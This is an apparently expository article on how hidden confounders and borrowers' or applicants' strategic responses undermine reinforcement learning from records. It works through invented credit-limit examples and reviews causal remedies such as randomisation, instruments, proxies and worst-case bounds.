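# Hidden Causes and Strategic Responses in Reinforcement Learning: Evidence from Lending and Hiring

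## What reinforcement learning assumes about its world

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the rewards that follow actions. The program tries actions, or works from records of actions that people took, and estimates which bring the most reward in which circumstances, without being shown the right answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) traces the field to animal psychology, game-playing programs and the mathematics of optimal control. Some of its most famous results are in board games, but the same methods can be used to decide how much credit a bank extends to a customer or which applicants an employer interviews.

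Lending and hiring differ from board games in two important ways that the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning leaves out. The loan officers and recruiters who made past decisions often knew things that never reached the company's database. Borrowers and applicants can also change their behaviour once they work out how the company decides.

### A lender's problem, written as a model

Suppose a lender reviews each customer's account once a month and either raises the credit limit or leaves it alone. The *state* is the information on file (the balance, the payment history, and the share of the limit in use). The *action* is raising the limit or leaving it alone. The *reward* is the month's profit on the account, net of any default. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, such as "raise the limit of anyone who uses less than 30% of it". Since a policy may involve chance,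 it is usually written as $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$.

In the simplest version, called a *contextual bandit*, each case is unrelated to the last. The lender chooses an action for each case and observes that action's reward. It never finds out what the same customer would have done with the other credit limit.

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, adds consequences over time, because a raise this month changes the balance next month. It has five parts, $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$. $S$ and $A$ are the sets of states and actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ follows when the lender takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards: at 0.99, a dollar of profit next month counts as 99 cents now. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward that it earns on average:

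$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \dots \;\big|\; \pi\,\big]$$

The subscripts count the months, and $\mathbb{E}[\,\cdot \mid \pi\,]$ is the average over everything that chance may bring when $\pi$ picks the actions.

The lender can search for a good policy *online*, by trying policies on real customers and observing the results, or *offline*, by using its loan officers' past records. Offline learning is appealing because every failed experiment with credit costs the lender money.

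### Where the two assumptions enter

Offline learning assumes that the loan officers' decisions depended only on the recorded state, plus perhaps some randomness unrelated to the outcome. Suppose the officers also talked to each customer and got a sense of how secure the customer's job was. Job security would then affect both the officers' decisions and who defaults. Such a common cause of action and outcome is a *confounder*, and it is hidden if the files do not contain it.

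An invented example shows the damage. Half the customers have secure jobs, and officers raise the limit for 80% of them and 20% of the others. The default rates are as follows.

| | Secure job | Insecure job | Average in the files | Average if officers ignored job security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit raised | 5% | 25% | 9% | 15% |
| Limit unchanged | 4% | 12% | 10.4% | 8% |

A raise makes default more likely for both kinds of customer. In the files it appears to make default less likely, because the people who got raises were mostly the safe ones. A program that learned from these files would give raises freely. Rawat gives a retail example. If unrecorded shifts in demand move both a shop's prices and its sales, a program that learns from the sales data overestimates the revenue from high prices.

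*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) defines the assumption, which it calls "no unmeasured confounder", by two conditions. The recorded history must include everything in the modelled system that the past decision-maker took into account, and any other influence on the decision must be independent of the chance influences on the rest of the system.

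The other assumption, which researchers seldom state, is that the environment is *exogenous*, meaning that the same transition probabilities apply whichever policy the lender adopts. The notation implies this because $P$ and $R$ have no subscript for the policy. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, point out that the convergence proofs of reinforcement learning and the practice of testing a policy on historical data both depend on this assumption.

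### What the assumptions buy

They buy a fixed target. If $P$ and $R$ stay put, the value $V^*(s)$ of behaving as well as possible from state $s$ onward satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \right]$$

In words, the value of a state is the largest sum one can get by adding an action's immediate reward to the discounted value of wherever it leads. To solve the equation, one starts with any guess for $V$, substitutes it into the right-hand side, and repeats with the result. The mathematician David Blackwell proved in 1965 that each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. The guesses therefore converge to a single solution, and with finitely many actions, some fixed rule for choosing among them achieves it. Rawat calculates that cutting the error a hundredfold takes 44 rounds at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 459 at $\gamma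 = 0.99$.

A learner that does not know $P$ can still find the optimal policy. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a value estimate for each state-action pair and adjusts it after every observed step. It converges if the learner keeps trying every pair and the adjustments shrink slowly enough that learning never stops but fast enough that the noise averages out. This assumes that the quantity being estimated stays fixed. If $P$ changed whenever the policy improved, each improvement would change the equation the learner is trying to solve.

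When there is a hidden cause, the equation still has one solution, but the learner has put the wrong probabilities into it. Bareinboim and colleagues build a small example with two states and two actions in which passive records and experimental data each yield a regular MDP. In the experimental version, the best rule matches the action to the state and is worth 8.2. In the version from passive records, every action in every state has a value of 9, which is too high and gives no reason to choose one action over another. The rule that Bareinboim and colleagues take from this version is the exact reverse of the best one. More records of the same kind would not help, since a different environment could have produced identical records.

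In board games and simulators, both assumptions hold more or less by construction. The rules define $P$. The program makes its own moves, so the data don't depend on the private knowledge of someone like a loan officer, and it can play as many games as needed. Version 2.1 of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s, trained on 1.5 million games against itself.

Opponents in games adapt, but reinforcement learning can still work there because one side's gain is the other's loss. *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a result by the computer scientist Michael Littman that a learner in these zero-sum games can achieve optimal play against any opponent. The learner prepares for the reply that would hurt it most, and does at least as well against any other. This approach carries over badly to credit, because a lender that prepared for the worst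 possible borrower would never lend, even though lender and borrower both gain when the borrower repays.

### Reacting to an action, reacting to a policy

Some human reactions break the model, but an MDP can represent a reaction to an *action*. Suppose the lender raises a limit, and the borrower spends the extra credit and defaults. Default is one of the possible next states, and $P(s' \mid s, \text{raise})$ includes its probability. After enough raises, the lender can estimate that probability and weigh it against the profit.

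Now suppose borrowers discover the 30% rule, and some shift part of their balance to another card just before the monthly snapshot. They act before the lender does, in response to the *policy* rather than to any decision about their accounts. When the lender then raises the limit, its files show the same state and action as before, but the mix of borrowers in that state has changed.

To put invented figures on it, suppose that half the customers used less than 30% of their limits before the rule came in, and that a raise would lead to default for 6% of these and for 24% of the heavier users. If half the heavier users shift their balances in time, and are as risky as the rest of their group, the low-use group grows from 50 customers in every hundred to 75. Its default rate after a raise goes from 6% to 12%. The probability $P(\text{default} \mid s, \text{raise})$ has doubled although nobody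 has become a worse risk. The lender needs to write $P_\pi(s' \mid s, a)$, with the policy as a subscript, and the standard MDP has no place for one. (A recent line of work, performative reinforcement learning, starts from exactly this subscript; *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that most reinforcement learning research ignores the effect.)

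A change in $P$ does not create this problem if it would happen whichever policy the lender uses. In a recession, for example, the lender can catch up by retraining on fresh data. Retraining may not be enough when borrowers respond to the rule, because the new rule can set off a new response.

The natural model for such a situation is the *Markov game*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as the stochastic game. It has several players, each with its own actions and reward function, and the next state depends on what all of them do. The lender and each borrower are players, and a rival bank could be another. The value of the lender's policy depends on everyone else's policies, so the best policy is defined only once the others' policies are specified. The solution is instead an equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing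 only its own. Trivedi and colleagues note that every finite Markov game has at least one equilibrium, but that many have several, some of which can be much worse for the players than others.

An MDP is the special case in which the other agents keep their policies fixed. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that these agents can then be treated as part of the environment, which leaves an ordinary MDP. This stops working once the other agents learn. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that the return of a fixed policy can change when other agents update theirs, so returns could drift even if the lender changed nothing.

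### Why randomising cures only one of the failures

A hidden cause affects a lender's records before any training begins, but strategic responses to a new rule appear in them only after the lender deploys the rule and people find out about it. After a few rounds of retraining, the lender has both problems at once, because the newer records include people's responses to earlier rules.

Random assignment is an old remedy for hidden causes. Bareinboim and colleagues recall how the statistician Ronald Fisher arrived at it in the 1920s. Farmers tended to use pesticide on the best parts of their land, which made it look more effective than it was, so Fisher assigned it to plots at random. The lender can likewise decide raises by coin flip. Secure and insecure customers then get raises equally often, and the default rates are 15% and 8%, the true averages in the table above.

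The paper proves more generally that whenever the learner itself carries out a policy that uses only the states it observes, the resulting data satisfy the no-confounder condition. So the condition holds mainly because the learner controls the decision. Chance ensures that both actions occur in every kind of case, so that the learner can compare them. Offline learning therefore depends on an assumption about confounders that online learning doesn't need.

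Deciding loans by coin flip breaks the link between job security and the lender's decision, but it does nothing about how borrowers respond to the lender's rule. It even misleads the lender in one way, because the trial measures borrowers who have nothing to gain from rearranging their accounts. The lender then uses the results to design a rule that gives borrowers a reason to rearrange them.

A lender could instead randomise over whole policies, for example by running a different rule in each region for a year. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a similar setting, in which the learner draws a policy at random at the start of each episode and the environment responds to the policy drawn. People still respond to the lender's rule, but if they have time to adjust, the experiment lets the lender measure that response. To do this, the lender has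 to run every candidate rule on real customers.

### The argument that exploiting patterns undermines itself

Trivedi and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, use these observations to criticise mainstream AI research as a whole. In a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they call the dominant approach "solipsistic" and argue that it makes three unstated assumptions. The first, *exogeneity*, is that the process generating the data does not depend on the policy. The second, *stationarity*, is that the world after deployment matches the world of training and testing. The third, *singleton framing*, is that the system can be treated as a lone optimiser, with other agents as patterns to predict. Their main thesis, which concerns superintelligence, is that a system built this way, however capable, is unlikely to be cooperative. By cooperative they mean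 able to take part in the process through which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones. Only the narrower core of the argument matters for lending and hiring.

That core begins with definitions. A problem shows *endogenous non-stationarity* when deploying $\pi$ changes $P$ or $R$ through the adaptations of other agents. The *train-test-deploy gap* is the difference $J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi)$ between a policy's value under historical data and its value under the data that its own deployment brings about. And a family of policies with adjustable parameters $\theta$ is *self-undermining* at a given setting if the step that most improves the historical value lowers the deployed one:

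$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{train}} \cdot \nabla_\theta J_{\text{deploy}} < 0$$

A proposition with four conditions shows that the last definition fits some cases. The conditions are: (1) the other actors respond to the policy in the way that is best for them; (2) their response varies smoothly with $\theta$; (3) if their behavior is held fixed, any change that improves the historical value also improves the deployed value; and (4) their adaptations hurt the deployer. If the response is strong enough, its harm outweighs the direct gain, and the property follows by the chain rule.

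In a toy example, suppose a lender's profit is $10\theta - \theta g$, where $\theta$ is the weight its rule gives to low card use and $g$ is the amount of balance-shifting. The old records predate any shifting, so $J_{\text{train}} = 10\theta$, and more weight always looks better. Once the rule is in use, borrowers shift more as the rule rewards it more. If $g = \theta$, then $J_{\text{deploy}} = 10\theta - \theta^2$. A small increase in weight raises profit at a rate of $10 - \theta$ directly and lowers it at a rate of $\theta$ through the borrowers' response, so actual profit rises until the weight reaches 5. Between 5 and 10, more weight improves the result on old records but reduces actual profit.

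So the property holds over some range of policies when the response is strong enough, but the proposition does not establish how common such policies or responses are. The conclusion also depends largely on the condition that adaptation hurts the deployer. A borrower who moves debt to another card for a day games the rule by improving the score without reducing the risk. If the borrower pays the debt down instead, the risk falls and the lender gains from having prompted the change. The condition then fails, and $J_{\text{deploy}}$ may exceed $J_{\text{train}}$. The proof is only a sketch on this point, since it requires a large response but not a harmful one.

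The paper also argues informally that the more aggressively a system exploits old patterns, the faster others adapt, and that this effect grows with the system's capability. Its formal definition includes neither speed nor capability. The appendix collects many cases of adaptation, from search-engine spam to car insurance priced by monitored driving. These are good evidence that people and firms respond to deployed systems, but they do not establish that deployers who exploited a pattern harder ended up with less. The insurance case suggests the opposite if monitored drivers really do drive more carefully. On hiring, the paper says that candidates may adjust their résumés and recruiters their criteria, but it gives no data.

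*Hidden Causes and Strategic Responses in Reinforcement Learning* also considers the objection that a capable enough system could predict people's responses and plan around them. The paper answers that there is no history of how people behave towards a rule nobody has used yet, and that people may respond to the prediction in turn. A lender can model how borrowers model the lender, and so on, but the chain has to stop somewhere, and at that point someone's behaviour is again treated as fixed. The paper contrasts this with chess, where "self-play eventually exhausts the game tree". That claim about chess is loose, since Rawat puts the number of legal positions at about $10^{47}$, and the game's zero-sum structure explains the contrast better. The paper's answer also has less force for a consumer lender than for, say, a trading firm, because most borrowers know a trick or two but don't model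 the bank's model of them. A lender might do quite well by estimating how many borrowers will use each trick and how much money or effort it takes.

### Where the assumptions do no harm

Trivedi and colleagues themselves expect solipsistic methods to remain effective in narrow domains, and limit their argument to settings where people push back. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) states that, in theory, if the other agents are not learning, the environment is Markovian and single-agent algorithms suffice. When the other agents do learn, algorithms that ignore them may fail to converge in theory, but *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that such algorithms can perform satisfactorily in practice.

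Whether a lender or an employer can treat people as part of the environment depends on what they know about the rule, what they stand to gain from beating it, and how hard it is for them to change the features it uses. A bank that learns the best hour to send payment reminders can treat its customers this way, since they gain nothing by trying to influence the timing. If the bank sends the reminders at random hours while it learns, it also keeps hidden causes from biasing the results. A credit limit, however, is worth money to the customer, who can easily change their card use on the day it is recorded and may do so to get a higher limit.

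## Theory: learning from records with hidden causes

Adding profits to the job-security example shows what a hidden cause can cost a lender. Suppose half of the lender's customers have a stable income. The loan officer knows which customers these are, but the log doesn't include this information. She raises the credit limit for 90% of the stable customers and 10% of the unstable ones. Raising the limit earns the lender $100 on a stable customer and loses $120 on an unstable one. Leaving it unchanged earns $20 on a stable customer and $10 on an unstable one.

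With 100 customers of each kind, the figures are as follows.

| | Stable income | Unstable income | Average in the log | Average if applied to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise | 90 customers at +100 | 10 customers at −120 | 78 | −10 |
| Hold | 10 customers at +20 | 90 customers at +10 | 11 | 15 |

In the log, raising a customer's limit earned an average of (90 × 100 − 10 × 120) / 100 = $78, because 90% of the customers whose limits were raised were stable. Only half of all customers are stable, so raising everyone's limit would lose an average of $10 per customer. A program that uses the log averages would estimate that raising earns $67 more per customer than holding, when it actually earns $25 less.

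The officer earns $44.50 per customer, far more than either blanket rule. She raises half of all limits, but a program that copied only that rate, raising limits at random, would earn $2.50 per customer. Bareinboim and colleagues work through a medical version, in which a physician's treatments look like coin flips in the records but cure more than half the patients. A program that chose treatments by coin flip would exceed a 50% cure rate by only half as much as the physician does.

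### Seeing an action and forcing one

A *confounded Markov decision process* adds a hidden variable to the standard model. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) uses a definition in which the environment draws a hidden value $u$ from a distribution $P(u)$ at every step. The past decision-maker's choice $a = f_A(s,u)$, the reward $r = f_R(s,a,u)$ and the next state $s' = f_S(s,a,u)$ all depend on $u$. The learner sees the states, actions and rewards, but not $u$.

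When the learner deploys its own policy, that policy replaces $f_A$ and leaves the other two functions alone. The *do-operator* stands for this replacement. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is how often $s'$ followed in the cases where the officer chose $a$, and $P(s' \mid s, do(a))$ is how often it would follow if someone imposed $a$ on every case in state $s$:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_u P(s' \mid s,a,u)\,P(u \mid s,a)$$

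$$P(s' \mid s, do(a)) = \sum_u P(s' \mid s,a,u)\,P(u)$$

The two averages differ only in their weights. In the credit example, the average result of a raise in the log gives stable customers a weight of 0.9 and unstable customers a weight of 0.1. If the lender raised every limit, each group would have a weight of 0.5. This change in weights also lowers the average reward from 78 to −10.

Zhang and Bareinboim's *Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation* shows the effect on transitions with a small grid in which wind pushes a walker off course. The walker that produced the records could feel the wind. In the top-left corner, it stepped right when the wind blew south, which moved it diagonally, nearer the goal. A learner given the records without the wind will predict that stepping right moves it diagonally, but this happens only when the wind blows south. Standard methods,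 including Q-learning, got the values of the states wrong.

If the log recorded income, the lender could correct the estimate by averaging the results of a raise within each income group and weighting the groups by their share of all customers, which gives 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−120) = −10. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's *do-calculus* generalises this step. Given a diagram of what causes what, it provides three rules for rewriting an expression that contains *do* in terms of ordinary probabilities. The lender's log contains neither income nor anything that could stand in for it, so the rules can't remove *do* from the expression.

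### Why a longer log doesn't help

More data makes the lender more certain of the wrong number, because the average result in the log converges to $78 rather than to the correct value. The results of individual raises have a standard deviation of $66, so the average has a standard error of about 66 cents after 10,000 raises and about 7 cents after a million.

No other analysis of the same columns would do better. Suppose another lender's officer really does decide by flipping a coin. A raise there earns $100 nine times in ten and loses $120 otherwise, whoever gets it, and holding earns $20 one time in ten and $10 otherwise. This lender's log has the same frequencies as the first lender's, but here raising everyone's limit does earn $78 per customer on average. Since either lender could have produced the log, finding out which one the program is working for requires an experiment, another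 variable or an assumption.

### Selective labels

The credit-limit log contains a result for every customer, because accounts with unchanged limits still earn money. But data on new loans and hiring have a problem called *selective labels*, because lenders see repayment only from the applicants they approve, and employers see job performance only from the applicants they hire.

Suppose the same officer decides on new loans, with the same payoffs as for raises. The log shows an average profit of $78 on the applicants she approved and no outcomes for those she rejected. Nine in ten of the rejected applicants are unstable, so lending to them would have lost an average of $98 each. A lender that relaxes its standards because of the $78 average will start approving applicants from this unprofitable group.

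Selection can also distort the evidence about accepted applicants. The survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes confounding, where a hidden variable causes both the action and the outcome, from selection bias, where the data are filtered on something that two variables jointly cause. Suppose a loan officer approves anyone who has either a good credit score or a convincing explanation of their finances. Nearly everyone approved with a low score then has a convincing explanation, and many of them repay. The score therefore looks almost useless among approved borrowers, though it might predict repayment very well in the full pool of applicants. Researchers who test hiring algorithms on company records have to check for this kind of hidden selection.

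If the officer turned down every applicant with a certain kind of file, the log contains no evidence, not even biased evidence, about lending to such people. Zhang and Bareinboim call this a lack of overlap. They treat it alongside confounding because either problem alone is enough to leave a policy's value undetermined.

### Randomising, and asking the officer first

If the lender decides raises by coin flip, it observes the true averages of −10 and 15. To do this, it must be able to enforce the result of each flip. The trial also costs money, because a customer in it brings in $2.50 on average, compared with $44.50 under the officer's decisions. Randomising 2% of decisions would therefore cost 84 cents per customer across the whole business. With selective labels, randomising also means lending to some people the officer would have refused.

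The trial's results alone favour holding every limit, which earns $15, a third of what the officer already makes. The trial removes the bias by using a coin flip in place of her judgement, which also discards what she knows.

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, describe how a learner can use the action it is inclined to take as information about a hidden cause. In their example, a casino has two slot machines that sense whether a gambler is drunk. Drunkenness and the machines' blinking lights together determine which machine a gambler is drawn to, and the casino sets the odds so that this machine pays badly. Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time. Inspectors who assign machines at random find a win rate of 30% on both, the legal minimum. Standard bandit algorithms do no better than this, because neither machine is better on average. But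 a gambler who notices which machine he is about to play and then plays the other one wins 45% of the time.

The method treats the intended action $i$ as one more piece of information. It chooses the action $a$ with the highest expected payoff among people with that intention,

$$\arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[\,Y_a \mid i\,],$$

where $Y_a$ is the payoff if $a$ is carried out. To estimate these averages, the experimenter interrupts each decision-maker just before the act, notes the intention, and randomises within each intention group.

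With only two actions, a lender that has both the ordinary log and a randomised trial can calculate the missing averages. Raising everyone's limit earns −10 on average. The half whose limits the officer would have raised earn 78, so the other half must earn −98, because 0.5 × 78 + 0.5 × (−98) = −10. The same calculation for holding limits completes the table.

| | Officer intends to raise | Officer intends to hold |
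|---|---|---|
| Raise anyway | 78 | −98 |
| Hold anyway | 19 | 11 |

The lender should follow the officer in both columns, which restores the $44.50. It has learned this without seeing any incomes. This is still less than the $55 it would earn by acting on income directly, because the officer's intention is an imperfect signal of income.

*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) objects that learning from a decision-maker's intentions suits people better than programs. A gambler may not know what influences his choices, but a program's interface defines its inputs, so a learner with access to the program can identify what its decisions depend on. If the program reads only the customer's file, its intention adds no information beyond the file. A lender that wants to use this method must therefore keep paying officers to form opinions after it has automated the decision, and the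 officers need a reason to keep doing so carefully.

### Instruments

An administrative routine can sometimes partly replace the coin flip. Suppose customers are assigned to one of two officers by rotation. The strict officer raises the limit for 80% of stable customers and no unstable ones. The lenient officer raises it for all stable customers and 20% of unstable ones. Their combined log has the same averages as before, $78 and $11. The strict officer raises 40% of limits and earns $47 per customer, while the lenient one raises 60% and earns $42. Rotation gave them the same mix of customers, so the 20 extra raises per hundred customers cost the lender $500, or $25 each, which equals the true gap between raising and holding.

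Here the officer's identity is an *instrument*. Liao, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Instrumental Variable Value Iteration for Causal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, require an instrument to be related to the action and independent of everything else that influences the outcome. A lenient officer who is also slow to chase late payments would violate the independence condition. Their example uses about 180,000 records of births in Pennsylvania between 1995 and 2009. Sicker babies may go to hospitals with better intensive care, which would make those hospitals look worse than they are. The instrument is the extra distance a mother must travel to reach such a hospital, which influences where she gives birth but plausibly has no other effect on the baby.

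To extend the idea to a sequence of decisions, Liao and colleagues write the next state as $s' = F(s,a) + e$, where $e$ is the hidden cause. If $z$ is the instrument, $e$ averages to zero at every value of $z$, and so

$$\mathbb{E}[F(s,a) \mid z] = \mathbb{E}[s' \mid z].$$

The right-hand side is in the records, and with enough variation in $z$ the learner can solve for $F$. The plus sign is also an assumption, because it means that the hidden cause shifts the outcome by the same amount whatever the action. The credit example breaks this assumption, since a stable income is worth $220 to the lender after a raise and only $10 otherwise.

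The rotation gave the right answer only because the lenient officer's extra raises went equally to stable and unstable customers. Suppose instead that both officers raise the limits of 90% of stable customers, but that among unstable customers the strict officer raises none and the lenient officer raises 20%. The combined log is the same as before, but the calculation now gives a loss of $130 per raise. That figure is correct only for unstable customers, because an instrument measures the effect on the people whose treatment it changes, and here those people are all unstable customers.

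A weak instrument also requires a lot of data. Liao and colleagues prove a guarantee in which the number of records required grows with the inverse fourth power of the instrument's strength, so an instrument half as strong requires sixteen times as many. Lenders have other candidate instruments, including the policy itself when applicants hold private information.

### Proxy variables

A *proxy* is a recorded trace of the hidden cause. Say the log notes whether each customer paid the last phone bill on time, and a survey has established that 90% of stable customers and 30% of unstable ones do. Of the people who got a raise, those who paid on time are then 96.4% stable, and they earned the lender $92.14 on average. Those who paid late are 56.3% stable and earned it $3.75. If $S$ and $U$ are the results of a raise for stable and unstable customers, then

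$$0.964\,S + 0.036\,U = 92.14, \qquad 0.563\,S + 0.437\,U = 3.75.$$

Apart from rounding error, the solution is $S = 100$ and $U = -120$, and weighting the two equally gives an average of −10. This method works only if the phone bill is related to the officer's decision and the lender's profit only through income. Stable and unstable customers must also differ in how often they pay on time. If 60% of each group paid on time, the two equations would be identical and have no unique solution.

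A lender without such a survey needs a second proxy. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) takes both proxies from the sequence itself, using past and present observations of a patient as proxies for a risk that the doctor knew but nobody recorded. The method requires certain matrices of probabilities to be invertible, which extends the requirement that the two equations differ to variables with many values. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos note that this condition fails if the hidden cause is drawn independently at every step, because past observations then contain no information about it.

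The choice of remedy therefore depends partly on how long the hidden cause lasts. The confounded MDP defined above draws $u$ afresh at every step, so it fits a passing cause, such as the wind on the grid, but these proxies can't capture such a cause. They can capture a stable income because it lasts for years, but the confounded MDP fits it badly once the lender makes more than one decision about the same customer.

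Venkatesh and Malikopoulos test their method on a simulated intensive-care patient with four recorded levels of severity, three treatments and a hidden risk, high or low. Their learner predicted the patient's course more accurately than a naive one from the second hour on, but the policy it found earned only about 1.4% more. The theorem doesn't guarantee this gain, because it requires an invertible matrix relating underlying states to observations. Four severity levels and two risk levels make eight states, so the matrix relating them to the four observations isn't square and has no inverse.

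The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a more favourable test on three invented bandit problems, in which a policy that used a proxy outperformed one that did not, and its advantage grew as the confounding grew stronger. Because only one policy had the proxy, the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the causal method from that of an extra column of data.

Lenders may also have several incomplete datasets, perhaps one from a region with a usable instrument and another from a region with good proxies. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, give conditions under which combining such datasets determines the effects of actions in a new setting when no single dataset would. The conditions include knowing which mechanisms differ between the places, and a lender would have to justify any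 claim to know this case by case.

### Worst-case bounds

A lender with neither an experiment nor a helpful variable can still calculate a range for the average result of each action. In the log, half the customers got a raise, and they brought in an average of $78. For the other half, suppose the lender knows only that every customer brings in between −$120 and $100. Raising everyone's limit must then earn an average of between 0.5 × 78 + 0.5 × (−120) = −$21 and 0.5 × 78 + 0.5 × 100 = $89 per customer. The same reasoning puts the average for holding everyone's limit between −$54.50 and $55.50. Both ranges contain the true average, and each is $110 wide however long the log is.

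Zhang and Bareinboim build this reasoning into the Bellman equation. In the version that Li and colleagues use for finding a policy, the lower bound $\underline{Q}(s,a)$ on the value of an action is

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = P(a \mid s)\Big[\tilde R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} \underline{Q}(s',a')\Big] + P(\neg a \mid s)\Big[r_{\min} + \gamma \min_{s'} \max_{a'} \underline{Q}(s',a')\Big].$$

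Where the past decision-maker took action $a$, the equation uses the recorded rewards $\tilde R$ and transitions $\tilde P$. For the remaining share of cases, $P(\neg a \mid s)$, it assumes the lowest possible reward followed by the worst possible state. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that their bounds on the value of a given policy are as tight as the records allow without further assumptions. The bounds also cover missing overlap, since the equation uses only the worst case if nobody ever took the action.

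A cautious learner picks the policy with the best lower bound. In the credit example, it would raise everyone's limit, because the lower bound is −$21 for raising limits and −$54.50 for holding them unchanged. The lender would then lose $10, which is within the bound, but holding would have earned it $15. If the lender knows that an unchanged limit always earns between $0 and $20, the range for holding shrinks to between $5.50 and $15.50, and a cautious learner would choose to hold.

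*Sensitivity analysis* narrows the range by assuming a limit on how strong the hidden cause can be. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting an estimate when the resulting range is narrow and collecting more data when it is wide. This advice can mislead if the assumed limit is too low. Suppose the lender assumes that, under either action, average results would differ by at most $50 between the customers who received that action and those who didn't. Raising then earns at least $53 and holding at most $36. This result looks decisive but is wrong, because the true difference for raises is $176. The lender cannot tell from the log that $50 was too low.

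### Tests on games and simulated robots

Li and colleagues turned the lower bound into a deep-learning algorithm, Causal-DQN, and tested it on twelve Atari video games. DQN (deep Q-network) is a form of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the values. A strong demonstrator saw the full screen as it played, but the learners saw its games with parts of the screen masked. In Pong, the mask hid the opponent. The demonstrator hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so to a learner that couldn't see the opponent, shots to the centre looked better than they were.

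Each learner trained for a million steps, and the results are averages over five runs. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, Causal-DQN averaged 1.04. An ordinary DQN that learned from the same records scored 0.10, a version with memory scored 0.09, and one trained by playing the masked game scored 0.13. Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in seven of the twelve games. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, Causal-DQN scored 21.0 and the ordinary DQN scored −20.8.

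The gap is very large, but hidden causes may not explain all of it. The algorithm assigns a worst-case value to every action the demonstrator didn't take, which keeps it close to a very good player even without confounding. The three comparison learners had no such penalty. The DQN trained on the masked games usually began to improve after about three million steps, so stopping at one million favours the algorithm. The researchers also masked things that the demonstrator looked at but didn't need. In Pong, for example, the opponent follows a fixed routine, so a player can win by watching only the ball and its own paddle. A lending log that omits income, by contrast, lacks information the lender needs.

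*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) studies simulated robots, where actions are continuous and the learner can practise as well as use records. It uses an upper bound instead of the lower one, filling gaps in the records with the best case. This gives each state $s$ an optimistic score $\phi(s)$, and the learner receives a bonus of $\gamma\phi(s') - \phi(s)$ for moving from $s$ to a more promising state $s'$. Poor records can slow learning, but bonuses of this form don't change which policy is best.

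The team created 18 confounded environments from six tasks by deleting measurements, such as a joint's angle, that the robots in the records could use. They scaled the scores so that a plain learner with the same missing measurements scored 1. The new method averaged 1.29. Bonuses from conservative Q-learning, a standard offline method that guards against untried actions but not against hidden causes, lowered the average to 0.85. Compared with the Atari result, this is better evidence that caution alone isn't enough.

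A learner with memory had an even higher average, 1.93, because in some tasks it could apparently infer the missing measurement from the recent past. But it failed badly in others, and its average over the middle half of the scores was only 0.88, against 1.09 for the new method. The new method did worse than the plain learner in three of the 18 environments. Its gains were largest when the missing measurement mattered a lot but the task was still possible without it. For a hopping robot that couldn't sense its thigh joint, the return rose from 1,450 with the plain learner to 2,762 with the new method. When the robot could sense none of its joint or torso angles, the new method scored 305 and the plain learner 304.

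### Reinforcement bias

The remedies so far assume a fixed log, but a lender that acts on its estimates also affects what data the next log contains. *Reinforcement bias* is the error that arises when a biased estimate changes the learner's decisions and those decisions generate the data for the next estimate.

Suppose the lender's program estimates from the log that raises are worth $78, and managers tell officers to grant more of them. The officers grant more but still refuse some customers they know to be unstable. After retraining, the program still rates raising above holding, so the managers push for even more raises.

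| | Stable customers raised | Unstable customers raised | Log average, raise | Log average, hold | Actual profit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original log | 90% | 10% | 78 | 11 | 44.5 |
| After the first push | 98% | 30% | 48.4 | 10.3 | 34.7 |
| After the second push | 98% | 60% | 16.5 | 10.5 | 15.2 |

At every stage, the newest data favour raising more limits, but profit falls. By the end, the lender earns about what it would have earned by leaving every limit unchanged. The size of the bias also changes from round to round, so a correction calculated from the original log would be wrong for later logs.

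The loop depends on the officers' discretion. If the program made every decision from the file alone, its raises would no longer depend on income and the log average would drop to −10. But many lenders and employers keep a person in the process, for good reasons, and that person's private knowledge keeps entering the data. Randomising a small share of decisions in every round would expose the error at the first push.

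Selective labels create a different feedback loop, which full automation doesn't break. When a program overrates a group of applicants, it lends to them and records outcomes that can correct the error, but when it underrates a group, it refuses them and records no such outcomes.

### The people in the data stay as they were

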